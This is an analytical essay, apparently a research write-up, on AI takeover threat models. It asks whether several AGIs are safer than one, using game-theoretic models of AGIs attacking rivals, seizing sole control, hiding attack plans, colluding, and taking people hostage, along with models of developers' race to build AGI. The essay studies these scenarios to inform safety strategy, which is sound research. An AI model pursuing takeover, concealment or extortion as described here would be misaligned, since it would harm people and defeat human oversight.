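It is uncertain whether designers could produce AGIs like this. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four openly available language models to imitate copies of themselves instructed to be risk-averse. On the standard test, Google's two Gemma models learned to match those copies closely, while Alibaba's two Qwen models improved much less. But when the researchers changed the format of the questions, the best versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57%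 for other training methods. The larger Gemma model became too cautious about close decisions.

All four models also became more inclined to choose immediate rewards. Most designers would probably not want this side effect, but it is close to the short-sightedness that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein propose. The tests used imaginary gambles, so they are weak evidence of how an AGI would behave if it really could take over.

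### Uncertain positions, more rivals and more varied designs

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein next let both AGIs choose between attacking, defending and pursuing other goals. If the leader defends, the laggard's attack works only if the lag and the attack together take less time than the leader's defence. The leader may also strike first, so the laggard has good reason to defend. The leader usually attacks because, in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's view, a failed attack would leave it about as well off as a successful defence.

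If neither AGI knows whether it is ahead, each has to consider that it may be behind. For example, an AGI might know that one of them has a six-month lead but think it equally likely to be either one. It then has less confidence that its own attack would succeed and more reason to fear being attacked, so the authors expect it to defend.

But this works only if a defence would save an AGI that is behind. The table shows what happens to an AGI if its rival attacks, assuming the leader can always defend in time.

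| | Attack takes longer than lag plus defence | Attack takes less time than lag plus defence |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and attacks | Wins sole control | Wins sole control |
| Ahead and defends | Survives | Survives |
| Behind and attacks | Loses everything | Loses everything |
| Behind and defends | Survives | Loses everything |

When attacks are slow, defending keeps the AGI safe whether it is ahead or behind. If it thinks the two are equally likely, it will defend unless it values winning more than it fears losing everything. When attacks are fast, defending saves it only if it is ahead, and then it could have won by attacking. So if it expects its rival to attack, it should attack too. It might still hold back if it expected its rival to hold back and thought it would lose more from a failed attack than it would gain from victory. Uncertainty about which AGI is ahead is therefore most useful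 when the one behind could have defended itself anyway.

An AGI might also be able to infer whether it is the leader. If the lag is longer than the attack takes and the leader always attacks, the laggard never finishes takeoff. Any AGI that does finish can therefore conclude that it is probably the leader, even if the projects keep secrets from each other.

More projects can also mean more rivals for the leader to beat. If the leader has a 92% chance of beating each one and the results are independent, it has a 78% chance of beating all of them when there are three and a 43% chance when there are ten. Dividing its resources between them would lower these chances further.

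Rivals that are far behind add less to this difficulty. If attack and defence times are the same for everyone, a leader that can disable the runner-up can also disable every project further behind. A project in tenth place would then help only by diverting some of the leader's resources, yet it could still let an AGI loose.

The more the rival AGIs differ, the more independent the outcomes of the leader's attacks on them become. If three rivals run almost the same software, one attack may work on all of them, and the leader's chance of disabling all three stays close to 92%. If they have different weak points, that chance could fall towards 78%, and planning three different attacks would also take longer. Variety therefore helps most when several rivals are close to the leader, because three different AGIs that are all a year behind might be as easy to disable as three copies.

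### If AGIs can bargain

The timing model assumes that AGIs cannot settle their disputes, although war normally leaves less to share. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a standard bargaining model to explain why rational opponents might fight anyway. Suppose the leader has a 92% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the disputed resources. On average, the leader would end up with 73.6% of the original resources and the laggard with 6.4%. Both would do better under any agreement that gives the leader between 73.6% and 93.6% and the laggard the rest.

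The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that even rational parties may fight if they have private information and a reason to lie about it, or if they cannot trust each other to keep an agreement. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both conditions would probably hold between AGIs.

Keeping AGIs ignorant of each other's strength can make a settlement impossible. Suppose the leader thinks it has a 92% chance of winning, but the laggard thinks the leader's chance is only 50%. The leader will want at least 73.6% of the resources and the laggard at least 40%, so no division can satisfy both because their demands add up to 113.6%.

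Trust is harder to establish. The laggard has little reason to give anything up if the leader can still attack afterwards, especially if the concession makes the leader stronger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that states racing to build superintelligence face a similar problem, because nobody could punish a country with a decisive strategic advantage for breaking its promises. It also warns that learning more about a rival's progress could make a country more afraid of that rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that tries to avert a preventive war by convincing its rival that it would not abuse such an advantage.

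Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that, if outcomes are uncertain and capability grows at least linearly, the leader's chance of winning will stay the same or rise. This is not always true. They mention two formulas for the leader's chance, where C₁ is the computing power that the leader spends on the conflict and C₂ is what the laggard spends:

- Ratio formula: C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m)
- Difference formula: 1 / (1 + e^(k(C₂ − C₁)))

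The constants m and k set how much an advantage in computing power matters. Suppose each AGI gains one unit a month and the laggard is six months behind. The leader is always six units ahead, so the difference formula gives it a constant chance. With m set to 1, the ratio formula gives the leader a 67% chance when it has 12 units and the laggard has 6, but only 53% when they have 60 and 54.

A leader whose advantage is shrinking has a reason to attack soon. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* discusses this motive for preventive war and argues that sudden shifts in power may be especially dangerous. The shift in the simple timing model is extreme, because the leader goes from certain victory to certain failure as soon as the laggard finishes its defence.

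AGIs might solve the trust problem in ways that people cannot. They could make conditional commitments, such as a binding promise not to attack as long as the other side makes the same promise. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that such a commitment can solve a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by betraying the other but both would be better off if both cooperated. An unconditional promise to cooperate would not solve it, because the other side would still gain by betrayal.

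One way to make such promises believable would be to let AGIs read each other's code. Programs with this access can fully cooperate even if they meet only once, according to the research reviewed in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025). Early methods required the programs to match exactly, but later ones let a program cooperate once it can prove that the other will cooperate in return. If peace between AGIs depended on reading code, giving them less information about rivals would make peace harder, and making their designs more varied might too.

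Binding commitments can also make things worse. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that they make threats more believable and could start a race to commit first.

### Uncertain results, repeated contests and unequal speeds

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that dropping their remaining assumptions would change how most of the measures work. Increasing the number of projects is an exception, because it can help in more cases when outcomes are uncertain. Under either of the formulas above, two equally strong AGIs have an even chance, so removing the lag cuts the leader's chance of success to 50%. In the simple model, the leader would still be certain to win if defence took longer than attack.

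Allowing for uncertainty about who wins also supports Bostrom's view that the speed of takeoff matters. Suppose the ratio formula applies with m = 1 and the laggard is six months behind. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is twice as strong and has a 67% chance of winning. If it doubles every two months, the leader is eight times as strong and has an 89% chance.

AGIs may also have more than one opportunity to attack. If a measure cuts the leader's chance of success to 10% per attempt, and the leader attacks once a year, it still has a 65% chance of winning within ten years. But repeated contact also gives an AGI a reason to behave well, since its rivals can punish it later.

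*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) provides a little experimental evidence on this. Language models played a repeated game in which they could start a war. In the basic version, 65% of games ended in conflict, and nearly all of the wars began immediately, despite the prospect of future rounds. Wars started a little later on average in versions with more than two players or a limited number of rounds. When the models could send public messages, the share of games ending in conflict fell to 42.5%. This drop counts slightly against the assumption that AGIs could never settle a dispute, though current language models may be a poor guide to how AGIs would behave.

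The authors also assume that every AGI takes the same time to complete takeoff, to attack and to defend. They recognise that aligned AGIs might be slower because of an "alignment tax", another name for the safety tax. They think giving each AGI its own times would be easy but would make the model harder to use.

Even a small slowdown from safety features could change which AGIs survive. Suppose takeoff lasts a year, the laggard finishes it 45 days after the leader, an attack takes 100 days and a defence takes 50. The laggard is ready 95 days after the leader finishes takeoff, so it survives. Now suppose only the laggard is aligned, and its safety features make it 2% slower. Its takeoff lasts about seven days longer and its defence takes one day longer, so it would be ready after about 103 days, but the leader disables it after 100.

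## Are people safer with several AGIs than with one?

The worked example simply assumed that people are more likely to end up safe if several AGIs survive (50%) than if one takes control (30%). Changing the number of AGIs is pointless unless a gap like this exists in reality. Because of the gap, the measure could raise the chance of a loose AGI by about 7% of its starting value before it did more harm than good. If people's chance of being safe with several AGIs were 40%, the limit would be about 3%. With no gap, any increase would leave people less safe.

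### The one-in-ten argument

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a thought experiment to argue that people are safer with several AGIs than with one. Suppose each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one AGI disables all the others, there is a 10% chance that the remaining one is aligned. If a large number of AGIs survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned, by the law of large numbers, so people would almost certainly have some advocates. Even if most AGIs were misaligned, people might keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

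The thought experiment does not specify how large the population has to be or how many advocates people need. The table uses illustrative numbers for both to show the chance that enough AGIs are aligned if each has an independent 10% chance of being aligned.

| Share of AGIs that must be aligned | One AGI | Ten AGIs | A hundred AGIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 65% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 55% |
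| 20% | 10% | 26% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 10% | 7% | Almost zero |

With ten AGIs, there is a 65% chance that at least one is aligned, which is much higher than the chance that a single AGI would be. But if people need at least three of the ten to be aligned, the chance is only 7%, which is lower than with a single AGI. With a hundred AGIs, the number aligned will almost certainly be at least five but less than thirty.

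Having more AGIs makes the aligned share more predictable but not larger. That is good for people if they need less than a tenth of the AGIs on their side, and very bad if they need much more. Someone who thinks people need 30% should prefer to gamble on a single AGI. If alignment is common, having more AGIs can help even when people need a majority. For example, if each AGI has a 60% chance of being aligned, people's chance of getting a majority is 60% with one AGI, 75% with eleven and 98% with 101.

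A small share of the world's resources may be enough for humanity to survive. On average, aligned AGIs control a tenth of those resources whether there is one AGI or many. A single AGI gives a 10% chance that an aligned AGI controls everything, while in a large population aligned AGIs would almost certainly control about a tenth. People who mainly want to survive should prefer the large population, because a tenth could probably support everyone alive today. There is no reason to prefer either for those who want as much of the future as possible to go well. All this assumes that the aligned AGIs can keep their share.

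### When AGIs succeed or fail together

The table is also based on the assumption that each AGI's alignment is independent of the others'. But if a company releases a hundred copies of one AGI, either all of them are aligned or none are, and even separate projects share methods, so their AGIs could fail for the same reasons. If all the AGIs are sure to succeed or fail together, a hundred of them are no safer than one.

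Partial dependence between AGIs makes it less likely that at least one is aligned, but it can make it more likely that several are. Suppose there is a 50% chance that ten AGIs all share the same fate and a 50% chance that they are independent. Compared with full independence, the chance that at least one is aligned falls from 65% to about 38%, but the chance that at least three are aligned rises from 7% to about 9%. The second figure rises because if any AGI is aligned when they share the same fate, all ten are, whereas independent AGIs would usually include only one or two aligned ones.

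The aligned share may also be smaller among the surviving AGIs than among all those that people build, since safety features could slow an aligned AGI's defence. If 60% of aligned AGIs and 80% of misaligned ones survive the early attacks, the aligned share falls from 10% to just under 8%. But the same safety features would also make an aligned AGI less likely to win sole control, so this effect does not clearly make either one AGI or several safer.

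### The cost of making AGIs more varied

More varied AGIs should fail more independently, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that they could also be harder to align with a single method. Suppose that ten AGIs share a design, and that one method has a 50% chance of aligning all of them and otherwise aligns none. If the ten had different designs, developers would have to adapt the method to each one, and each AGI's chance of being aligned might fall to 30% or even 10%.

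| | At least one aligned | At least three aligned | At least six aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One design, 50% chance for all | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten designs, 30% chance each | 97% | 62% | 5% |
| Ten designs, 10% chance each | 65% | 7% | 0.01% |

If people need only one advocate, variety helps as long as each AGI's chance of being aligned stays above about 7%. If they need three, that chance has to stay above about 26%. If they need six, variety does harm even when it makes alignment no harder. Ten independent AGIs with a 50% chance each would include at least six aligned ones only 38% of the time, compared with a 50% chance that a single AGI is aligned.

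Developers could all use the best-tested alignment method to shape their AGIs' goals but run them on different chips, operating systems and networks, so that the AGIs have different weak points. A hidden flaw in the method would still affect every AGI, so this is a good plan only if people have strong evidence that the method works.

A misaligned AGI may be easier to catch if the AGIs differ from one another. A reader commenting on *Multipolar AI is Underrated* points out that AIs with unrelated designs seem less likely to collude. This would help with debate, a form of oversight in which AIs argue against each other so that people can judge which is right. Experiments are needed to find out how independent today's models are.

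### What people could offer a coalition

Small states have influence partly because larger ones need their votes, ports or soldiers. It is less clear what people could offer an AGI that is better than they are at every kind of work. The same reader suggests that if two AGIs were fighting each other, people might still decide the winner by taking sides, even if they could not defeat either AGI themselves.

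This works only if the AGIs are closely matched, and it also depends on how many there are. Suppose people have 3% of all power, and any group with more than half gets its way.

| Power of each AGI | Can people decide the outcome? |
|---|---|
| 49% and 48% | Yes, because neither AGI has a majority without help |
| 60% and 37% | No, because the stronger AGI wins alone |
| 33%, 32% and 32% | No, because any two AGIs have a majority |
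| Four with 24.25% each | Yes, if they split two against two |

Having more AGIs does not always give people more influence, and adding a third can leave them with none. Even when people can decide which AGI wins a fight, an AGI that needs their help to win has little reason to look after them once the fight is over.

### Many AGIs can shut people out

Several AGIs could compete fiercely with each other and still leave nothing for people, just as rivalries among the world's nearly two hundred countries have not given wild tigers any say in how people use their forests. The danger is greatest if nearly all the most capable AGIs are misaligned and also produce most of the world's wealth and new technology. People would then depend on systems that had no reason to support them, however many there were.

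Having more AGIs might make a joint takeover less attractive. Suppose each AGI values complete control at 100 and cooperation with people at 20. If ten AGIs shared control equally, each would get only 10, so each would do better by cooperating with people. But if four of them could take over without the rest, each would get 25, and a takeover would be worthwhile. The value of cooperating may also fall as people lose power.

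Alignment may be harder to achieve than the figure of one in ten suggests. Some philosophers worry that human values are fragile, meaning that a powerful system with slightly wrong goals would create a future that people found worthless. Suppose one AGI wants people to report that they are happy, a second wants them to live as long as possible, and a third wants to protect them from injury. If each controlled a third of the world, the first might drug everyone, the second might keep bodies alive in hospital beds, and the third might lock people indoors. Each goal is close to something people want, but none of the three places would be good to live in.

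The result might be better if the three AGIs had to govern the same people and each could block the others. The second would object to drugs that shortened lives, and the first would object to confinement that made people miserable. A life acceptable to all three would probably be closer to what people want. But AGIs that can bargain might divide the world instead, since each could then do as it liked in its own part. If an AGI must match human values exactly to be an advocate for people, and each AGI has a 1% chance of doing so, there is only about a 10% chance that at least one of ten AGIs will.

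### Losing control without a fight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system ever tried to take it. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because societies cannot run without human work. In the United States, payments for labour have made up around 60% of national output for more than a century. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would lose their main source of income and much of their influence over what the economy produces. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

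Competition drives this process. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that does not, and a country that protects human jobs may fall behind its rivals. Workers have less reason to learn skills that AI is about to replace, so people become less useful even before AI overtakes them. Kulveit and colleagues quote a scenario by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which automated companies come to trade mainly with each other. Once these companies no longer need human workers or customers, they have no commercial reason to protect people.

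Critch thinks there is a 50% chance, on top of other dangers, that people will gradually hand control of the Earth to AGI and die out as a result. He puts most of that risk between 2030 and 2040. This is only one researcher's judgement, but if he is even roughly right, people are much less likely to be safe with several AGIs than the one-in-ten argument suggests.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments can restrain companies and voters can restrain governments, but that influence can also run the other way. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its wealth to shape government policy and public attitudes. Fixing one problem can also create another. Using AI profits to support everyone would leave people relying on a government that no longer needs them.

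In this account, every AI system may be doing what its owner asked, but that is not enough to make it aligned. An AGI that cared about people might see the danger and resist it, but doing so would put it at a disadvantage. Suppose aligned AGIs start with a tenth of all resources and spend a fifth of their income on people, while the others reinvest everything. If the aligned group grows by 8% a year and the others by 10%, the aligned group's share falls to about 4% after fifty years and below 2% after a hundred.

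People might not notice at first, because the aligned AGIs would be about 47 times richer after fifty years than at the start. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet even basic needs, for instance because AI systems have outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. A single aligned AGI would have no competitors, so it could keep spending on people without losing its position. The one-in-ten argument leaves out this advantage of a unipolar outcome.

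Gradual disempowerment can make people less safe in worlds where no power-seeking AGI gets loose, as well as in worlds with several AGIs. So someone who takes this danger seriously has less reason to value a multipolar outcome, but also less reason to fear that pursuing one will make a loose AGI more likely.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI income, requiring human oversight of important decisions and limiting what AI systems can own. They expect such limits mostly to gain time, since companies would have strong incentives to evade them and countries that adopted them could fall behind. They also suggest AI delegates that could represent people and keep up with faster competitors. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* similarly proposes personal AIs that find trading partners for people, negotiate on their behalf and check that the other side will keep the agreement. Making agreements easier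 to reach and check could help large groups of people act together. But a reliable delegate would have to be aligned, so this remedy works only if people have already made progress on alignment.

### War between AGIs

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recognise that people could become a "civilian casualty" of a long war between AGIs, even if many of the AGIs were aligned. People face the contest for sole control only once, but they may face the risk of war every year. Suppose ten AGIs survive, and people are safe as long as at least one is aligned and no ruinous war breaks out. People then start with a 65% chance of being safe. If the risk of a ruinous war is 1% a year, their chance of staying safe for a century is about 24%. If the risk is 1.9% a year, that chance is about 10%, which is no better than in the contest for sole control.

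The risk might not stay constant. In the simple timing model, an AGI that has finished its defence is permanently safe, so most of the danger would come early. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a high enough risk of war would make a single AGI the safer choice, but they do not estimate that risk. This is a serious gap in their argument, since a difference of one or two percentage points in the annual risk can change whether one AGI or several would be safer.

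An aligned AGI also gives its rivals a reason to threaten people. An AGI that doesn't care about people gains nothing by hurting them unless an aligned AGI would give something up to prevent it. The more the aligned AGI cares, the more useful people are as hostages. If it refuses to give in, its rival might carry out the threat to make the next one more believable, and enormous numbers of people could suffer. A single indifferent AGI ruling the world might kill everyone, but it would have no rival to extort by threatening them. Aligned AGIs could reduce the danger by refusing to give in to any such threat, as some governments do with kidnappers, but only if their rivals believed they would refuse.

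### AGIs that obey their owners

War could also come from AGIs that do what people tell them. The first AGIs may take orders from a company or government, because obedience could be easier to build than good judgement about what is best for everyone. Each owner would then have to worry that another might tell its AGI to hide, improve itself and attack when ready. If each owner has a 0.1% chance of giving that order in any year, the chance that at least one gives it within fifty years is 22% with five owners and 92% with fifty.

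Nine states have nuclear weapons, and none of them has used one in war since 1945. This is somewhat reassuring, but a nuclear attacker can expect retaliation, whereas an AGI with hidden copies of itself or an entirely new weapon might not. With more owners, more parties could punish an attacker, so each owner might be less likely to attack. For fifty owners to pose the same 22% risk as five, each would have to be ten times less likely to attack.

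This argument assumes that the first owner does not stop others from building AGIs. If it fails because attacking rivals is hard, later attackers should find it hard too. The danger is greatest if the first owner could have won but chose not to attack, and a less scrupulous owner later does. Even a lasting peace would leave a few owners with great power over everyone else, which is a separate danger.

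### Second chances

Supporters of a multipolar future argue that it gives people more than one chance to solve alignment. If the first AGI takes control, its designers have to succeed without having seen how such a system fails. If it doesn't, they can study its faults and build a better one. Suppose the first AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned, the second 20%, and so on up to 50% for the fifth. The chance that at least one of the five is aligned is then 85%, compared with 41% if each had a 10% chance. But this argument requires the early AGIs to leave people free to build the later ones. A misaligned AGI has good reason to prevent this, since each new AGI is a possible rival.

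Other AGIs might also keep a misaligned one under control. This works well when most AGIs are aligned and defence is not much harder than attack. In the one-in-ten example, however, misaligned AGIs would outnumber aligned ones nine to one. They would still have reason to stop any one of them from taking over, but they would do so to protect themselves, and people would benefit only by chance.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* focuses on the dangers of central control. A single controller could make the wrong values permanent, and one accident or deception could affect the whole world because fewer independent teams would be looking for flaws. Rival states might also launch a catastrophic attack to stop anyone from gaining sole control. Because the essay is mostly about human organisations, its warning that ruthless people would rise to the top does not apply to a single AGI, but its warnings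 about permanent values and pre-emptive attack do. It also lists serious dangers of a multipolar future, including the spread of AI-designed bioweapons and cyberattacks, and argues only that such a future may be the lesser evil and deserves more study.

Some of its proposals would help without changing how many AGIs survive. One is to build many AI services that each do a limited task, instead of one general agent. If this worked, there might be no power-seeking AGI, which would lower p. Another is to build more software like seL4, an operating system core that gives each component only the access it needs and has been mathematically proven to keep components separate. This would support a defence head start.

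### Attackers who have to stay hidden

A defender has to notice only one stage of an attacker's plan, so the attacker has to stay hidden through all of them. Some computer-security specialists call this the attacker's dilemma. It reverses the common saying that an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. If each stage carries a 10% risk of exposure, a plan with twenty stages has about a 12% chance of staying secret. Larger plots are also harder to hide, because any of the conspirators could reveal them.

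One hope is that several independent AGIs would find it hard to conspire against people, because each could benefit from warning people about the others. But copies of the same AGI would have less reason to betray each other, and a superintelligent AGI might prepare its attack where nobody was looking. Any warning would also have to come early enough for somebody to respond.

The chance of exposure needed to deter an attack also depends on how much the attacker would lose by failing. Suppose exposure always stops an attack. The leader in the earlier example had little to lose, so it would attack unless it saw at least an 89% chance of exposure. If it stood to lose as much as it could gain, a 50% chance would be enough to deter it.

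Several AGIs probably give people a better chance of surviving the first few years, at least if alignment is rare and people need only a few advocates. A single AGI would then very likely be misaligned, and nobody could correct it. The advantage is much less certain over longer periods, because competition can reduce the aligned AGIs' share and each year brings a new risk of war. Having several AGIs is therefore likely to help less than the one-in-ten argument implies, and it could make people less safe. This most weakens the case for reducing information about rivals and for uncertainty about position, because neither measure has any other known benefit.

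### The cost of making failure costly

Harsher punishment for a failed attack can make any war that breaks out worse for people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not weigh this harm against the benefit of deterrence. Suppose the threat of massive retaliation cuts the chance of war from 20% to 5%, but raises the chance that a war would kill everyone from 10% to 60%. The risk of extinction from war then rises from 2% to 3%, even though war is less likely. To make people safer, the threat has to reduce the chance of war by a larger factor than it increases the chance that a war would kill everyone.

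A moderate punishment can be worse than none. Only a loss of more than 920 would deter the confident leader in the earlier example, so increasing its loss after a failed attack from 10 to 500 would not change its decision. It would only make the retaliation more violent in the 8% of cases where the attack failed.

Cutting off trade with an attacker, instead of retaliating, could still harm people who depend on that trade. If AGIs run the farms and power stations, sanctions between them could leave people without food or electricity. The safest penalties would fall on the attacker alone. For example, each AGI could place some of its computing power under the control of the others and lose it if it attacked. The AGIs would need a reliable way to tell who had attacked, and they would have to set up the arrangement before any of them was strong enough to ignore it.

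## Race models: what more competitors do to speed and care

Projects race to build AGI long before any AGIs compete with each other. Their speed and care affect both p, the chance that an AGI gets loose, and people's chances of being safe if one does. Models of this race mostly suggest that extra competitors make AGI arrive sooner and its builders less careful.

### Why a shorter lag usually means an earlier AGI

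Suppose several projects work independently, and each has the same small chance of finishing in any given month, however long it has been running. Finishing times then follow an exponential distribution. If one project alone would take T years on average, the first of n projects finishes after T/n years on average, because there are n chances each month instead of one. The other n − 1 projects still have the same monthly chance of finishing, so the second finishes, on average, T/(n − 1) years after the first. The table uses a T of 20 years for illustration.

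| Projects | Average wait for the first AGI | Average lag before the second | Chance that the lag is under 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 years | 20 years | 0.4% |
| 4 | 5 years | 6.7 years | 1.2% |
| 10 | 2 years | 2.2 years | 3.6% |

Going from two projects to four gives people five fewer years to prepare and raises the chance of an AGI within ten years from 63% to 86%. It also cuts the average lag between the first and second AGI from 20 years to 6.7. But if attacks take weeks, the shorter lag does almost nothing for the second AGI, which would be just as helpless either way. Cutting the average lag to 30 days would take 244 projects, and the first AGI would then arrive after about 30 days too. People therefore lose most of their preparation time with the first few extra projects, while the benefit comes only with hundreds.

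Economists have long used models like this for patent races, in which each firm spends money to raise its chance of making a discovery first. A patent race ends once one firm wins, so the gap between first and second hardly matters. But shortening that gap is one of the main reasons for adding AGI projects.

The table assumes that every new project brings its own researchers and chips. The result changes if projects share a fixed supply. Suppose one project with all the researchers and chips would take 10 years on average, and a project with half of them would take 20. Two projects then give the same figures as in the table. Four projects with a quarter each would take 40 years apiece, so the first AGI would still arrive after 10 years, but the lag would fall from 20 years to 13. Splitting existing projects could therefore shorten the lag without making AGI arrive sooner.

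However, a small project may be much less than half as productive as one twice its size. Bostrom expects this in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* if projects keep their work secret, because each then has to make every discovery itself. If halving a project's resources cut its speed to a quarter, the first AGI would take 20 years with two projects, and the second would take another 40. With four projects, the first would take 40 years and the second another 53. People would gain time to prepare, but splitting the resources would lengthen the lag between the first and second AGI, which it was supposed to shorten.

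In practice, a new project probably does some of each. It hires people away from its competitors at first, but its money also draws new people into the field and pays for new chip factories.

### How a race makes developers less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster for everyone.

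A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and if e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. By giving up all its safety, the weakest possible team can match the strongest when μ is 1, but makes up only a fifth of the difference when μ is 5.

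Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. The simplest case is when no team knows anybody's capability, even its own, so all of them choose the same safety level, s. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and it values winning over a rival's success at s × e. But it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when:

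s = μ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, every team chooses full safety. The number of teams matters because a team with nine rivals will probably lose whatever it does. Its own safety level seldom affects the outcome, so it has little to lose by taking risks.

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is. If every team's capability is public, the leading team's safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to show the chance of disaster when e is 0.5.

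| Importance of skill | What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams | Ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (μ = 1) | Nothing | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Low (μ = 1) | Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 83% |
| Low (μ = 1) | Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 82% |
| High (μ = 5) | Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| High (μ = 5) | Its own capability | 3% | 1% | 17% |
| High (μ = 5) | Everyone's capability | 10% | 22% | 38% |

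Extra teams nearly always make a disaster more likely. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win a five-team race than a two-team race. With ten teams, the risk rises again because even fairly strong teams cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues think splitting a team would help only in very specific situations, and someone would have to ensure that the new teams didn't remember each other's capabilities.

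These percentages come from a very simple model, so only their direction deserves much trust. But in the earlier worked example, a rise of about 7% in p was enough to cancel the benefit of a multipolar outcome. Every increase in this table is proportionally larger than that.

Reducing enmity can lower the risk as much as reducing the number of teams. If e and μ are both 1 and all capabilities are public, the risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Halving e lowers the risk for five teams to 67%, as much as cutting the number of teams to two would.

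The model also assumes that the first AI decides everything, which the eight measures are meant to prevent. If developers expected several AGIs to survive, they would have less to fear from coming second, so e would be lower. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) similarly argues that countries have much less to fear from losing if AI gives the winner no decisive advantage, because the losers may catch up.

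Giving defence a head start looks like the best way to get this benefit, since it makes coming second safer without adding teams. More projects might also make the winner less likely to dominate, but this would affect how careful developers are only if they believed it beforehand.

### When developers know how strong their rivals are

Telling teams about each other's capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. The table shows the risk of disaster for two pairs of teams in the same model, with e at 0.5 and μ at 1.

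| Capabilities of the two teams | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 40% | 80% |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 40% | 0% |

When the teams are close, the leader has to give up most of its safety to stay ahead, and knowing how close they are doubles the risk. When they are far apart, the leader can be completely safe and still stay ahead, but only if it knows how large its lead is.

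Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, examined these two effects in a more general model of a race between two states. The stronger state is more likely to win but not certain to, unlike in the earlier model, where the team with the highest score always wins. Its chance of winning follows the difference formula for war between AGIs, with research performance in place of computing power. Economists often model innovation this way, and Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe (2003) connected such contests to patent races.

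The decisiveness of a race, m, determines how much a lead in performance raises a state's chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.2 has a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. More decisive races are generally more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety raises the chance of winning more.

In the main example, where enmity is 0.9 and μ is 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer if m is below about 6 and more dangerous if m is above it. When m is low, luck plays a large part, so two states that know they are level gain little by cutting corners and stay fairly careful. Secrecy makes such a race more dangerous because a weak state can't tell that it is too far behind to be worth racing. When m is high, a tiny lead is enough to win, and learning that they are level pushes both states to give up safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore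 confirm the earlier warning about public information, but only for highly decisive races. They also find that a race in which states don't know their own capability is never more dangerous than one in which each state knows only its own, though real developers are unlikely to know so little.

We do not know which kind of race AGI development would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is a version of an existing one, and low decisiveness when researchers have to search for an idea that works. On that view, if developers can reach AGI by scaling up known methods, it would be dangerous for them to learn that they are equally advanced. If AGI needs a new idea, they should probably know more about each other.

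The right policy may also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and scientists in the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible. The United States spent heavily on the project and went ahead with its first test even though some of its physicists still slightly feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The model suggests sharing information about capabilities early on and hiding it near the end, but that is also when outsiders would most need to know whether somebody was about to release a dangerous AGI.

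The paper illustrates the two effects with other Cold War examples. In 1957, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds by 1959. The United States rushed to catch up, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have prevented that race. Also in 1957, the very public launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik led the United States to speed up its own satellite programme, and it launched a satellite four months later.

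These cases show that both effects are plausible, but they do not test the model, because Emery-Xu, Park and Trager chose them to illustrate it. In a summary of their work, the three researchers warn readers not to rely too heavily on any single model, including their own.

They also consider the case where the loser's technology can cause a disaster too. Each state then benefits less from its own safety, since its rival's carelessness may cause a disaster anyway. If both states matter equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither knows its own or its rival's capabilities, safety can fall to 55% of its level when only the winner matters. A multipolar outcome is more like this case, because more than one AGI exists. So even if the prospect of several surviving AGIs makes developers less afraid of losing, it could also give each of them less reason to be careful.

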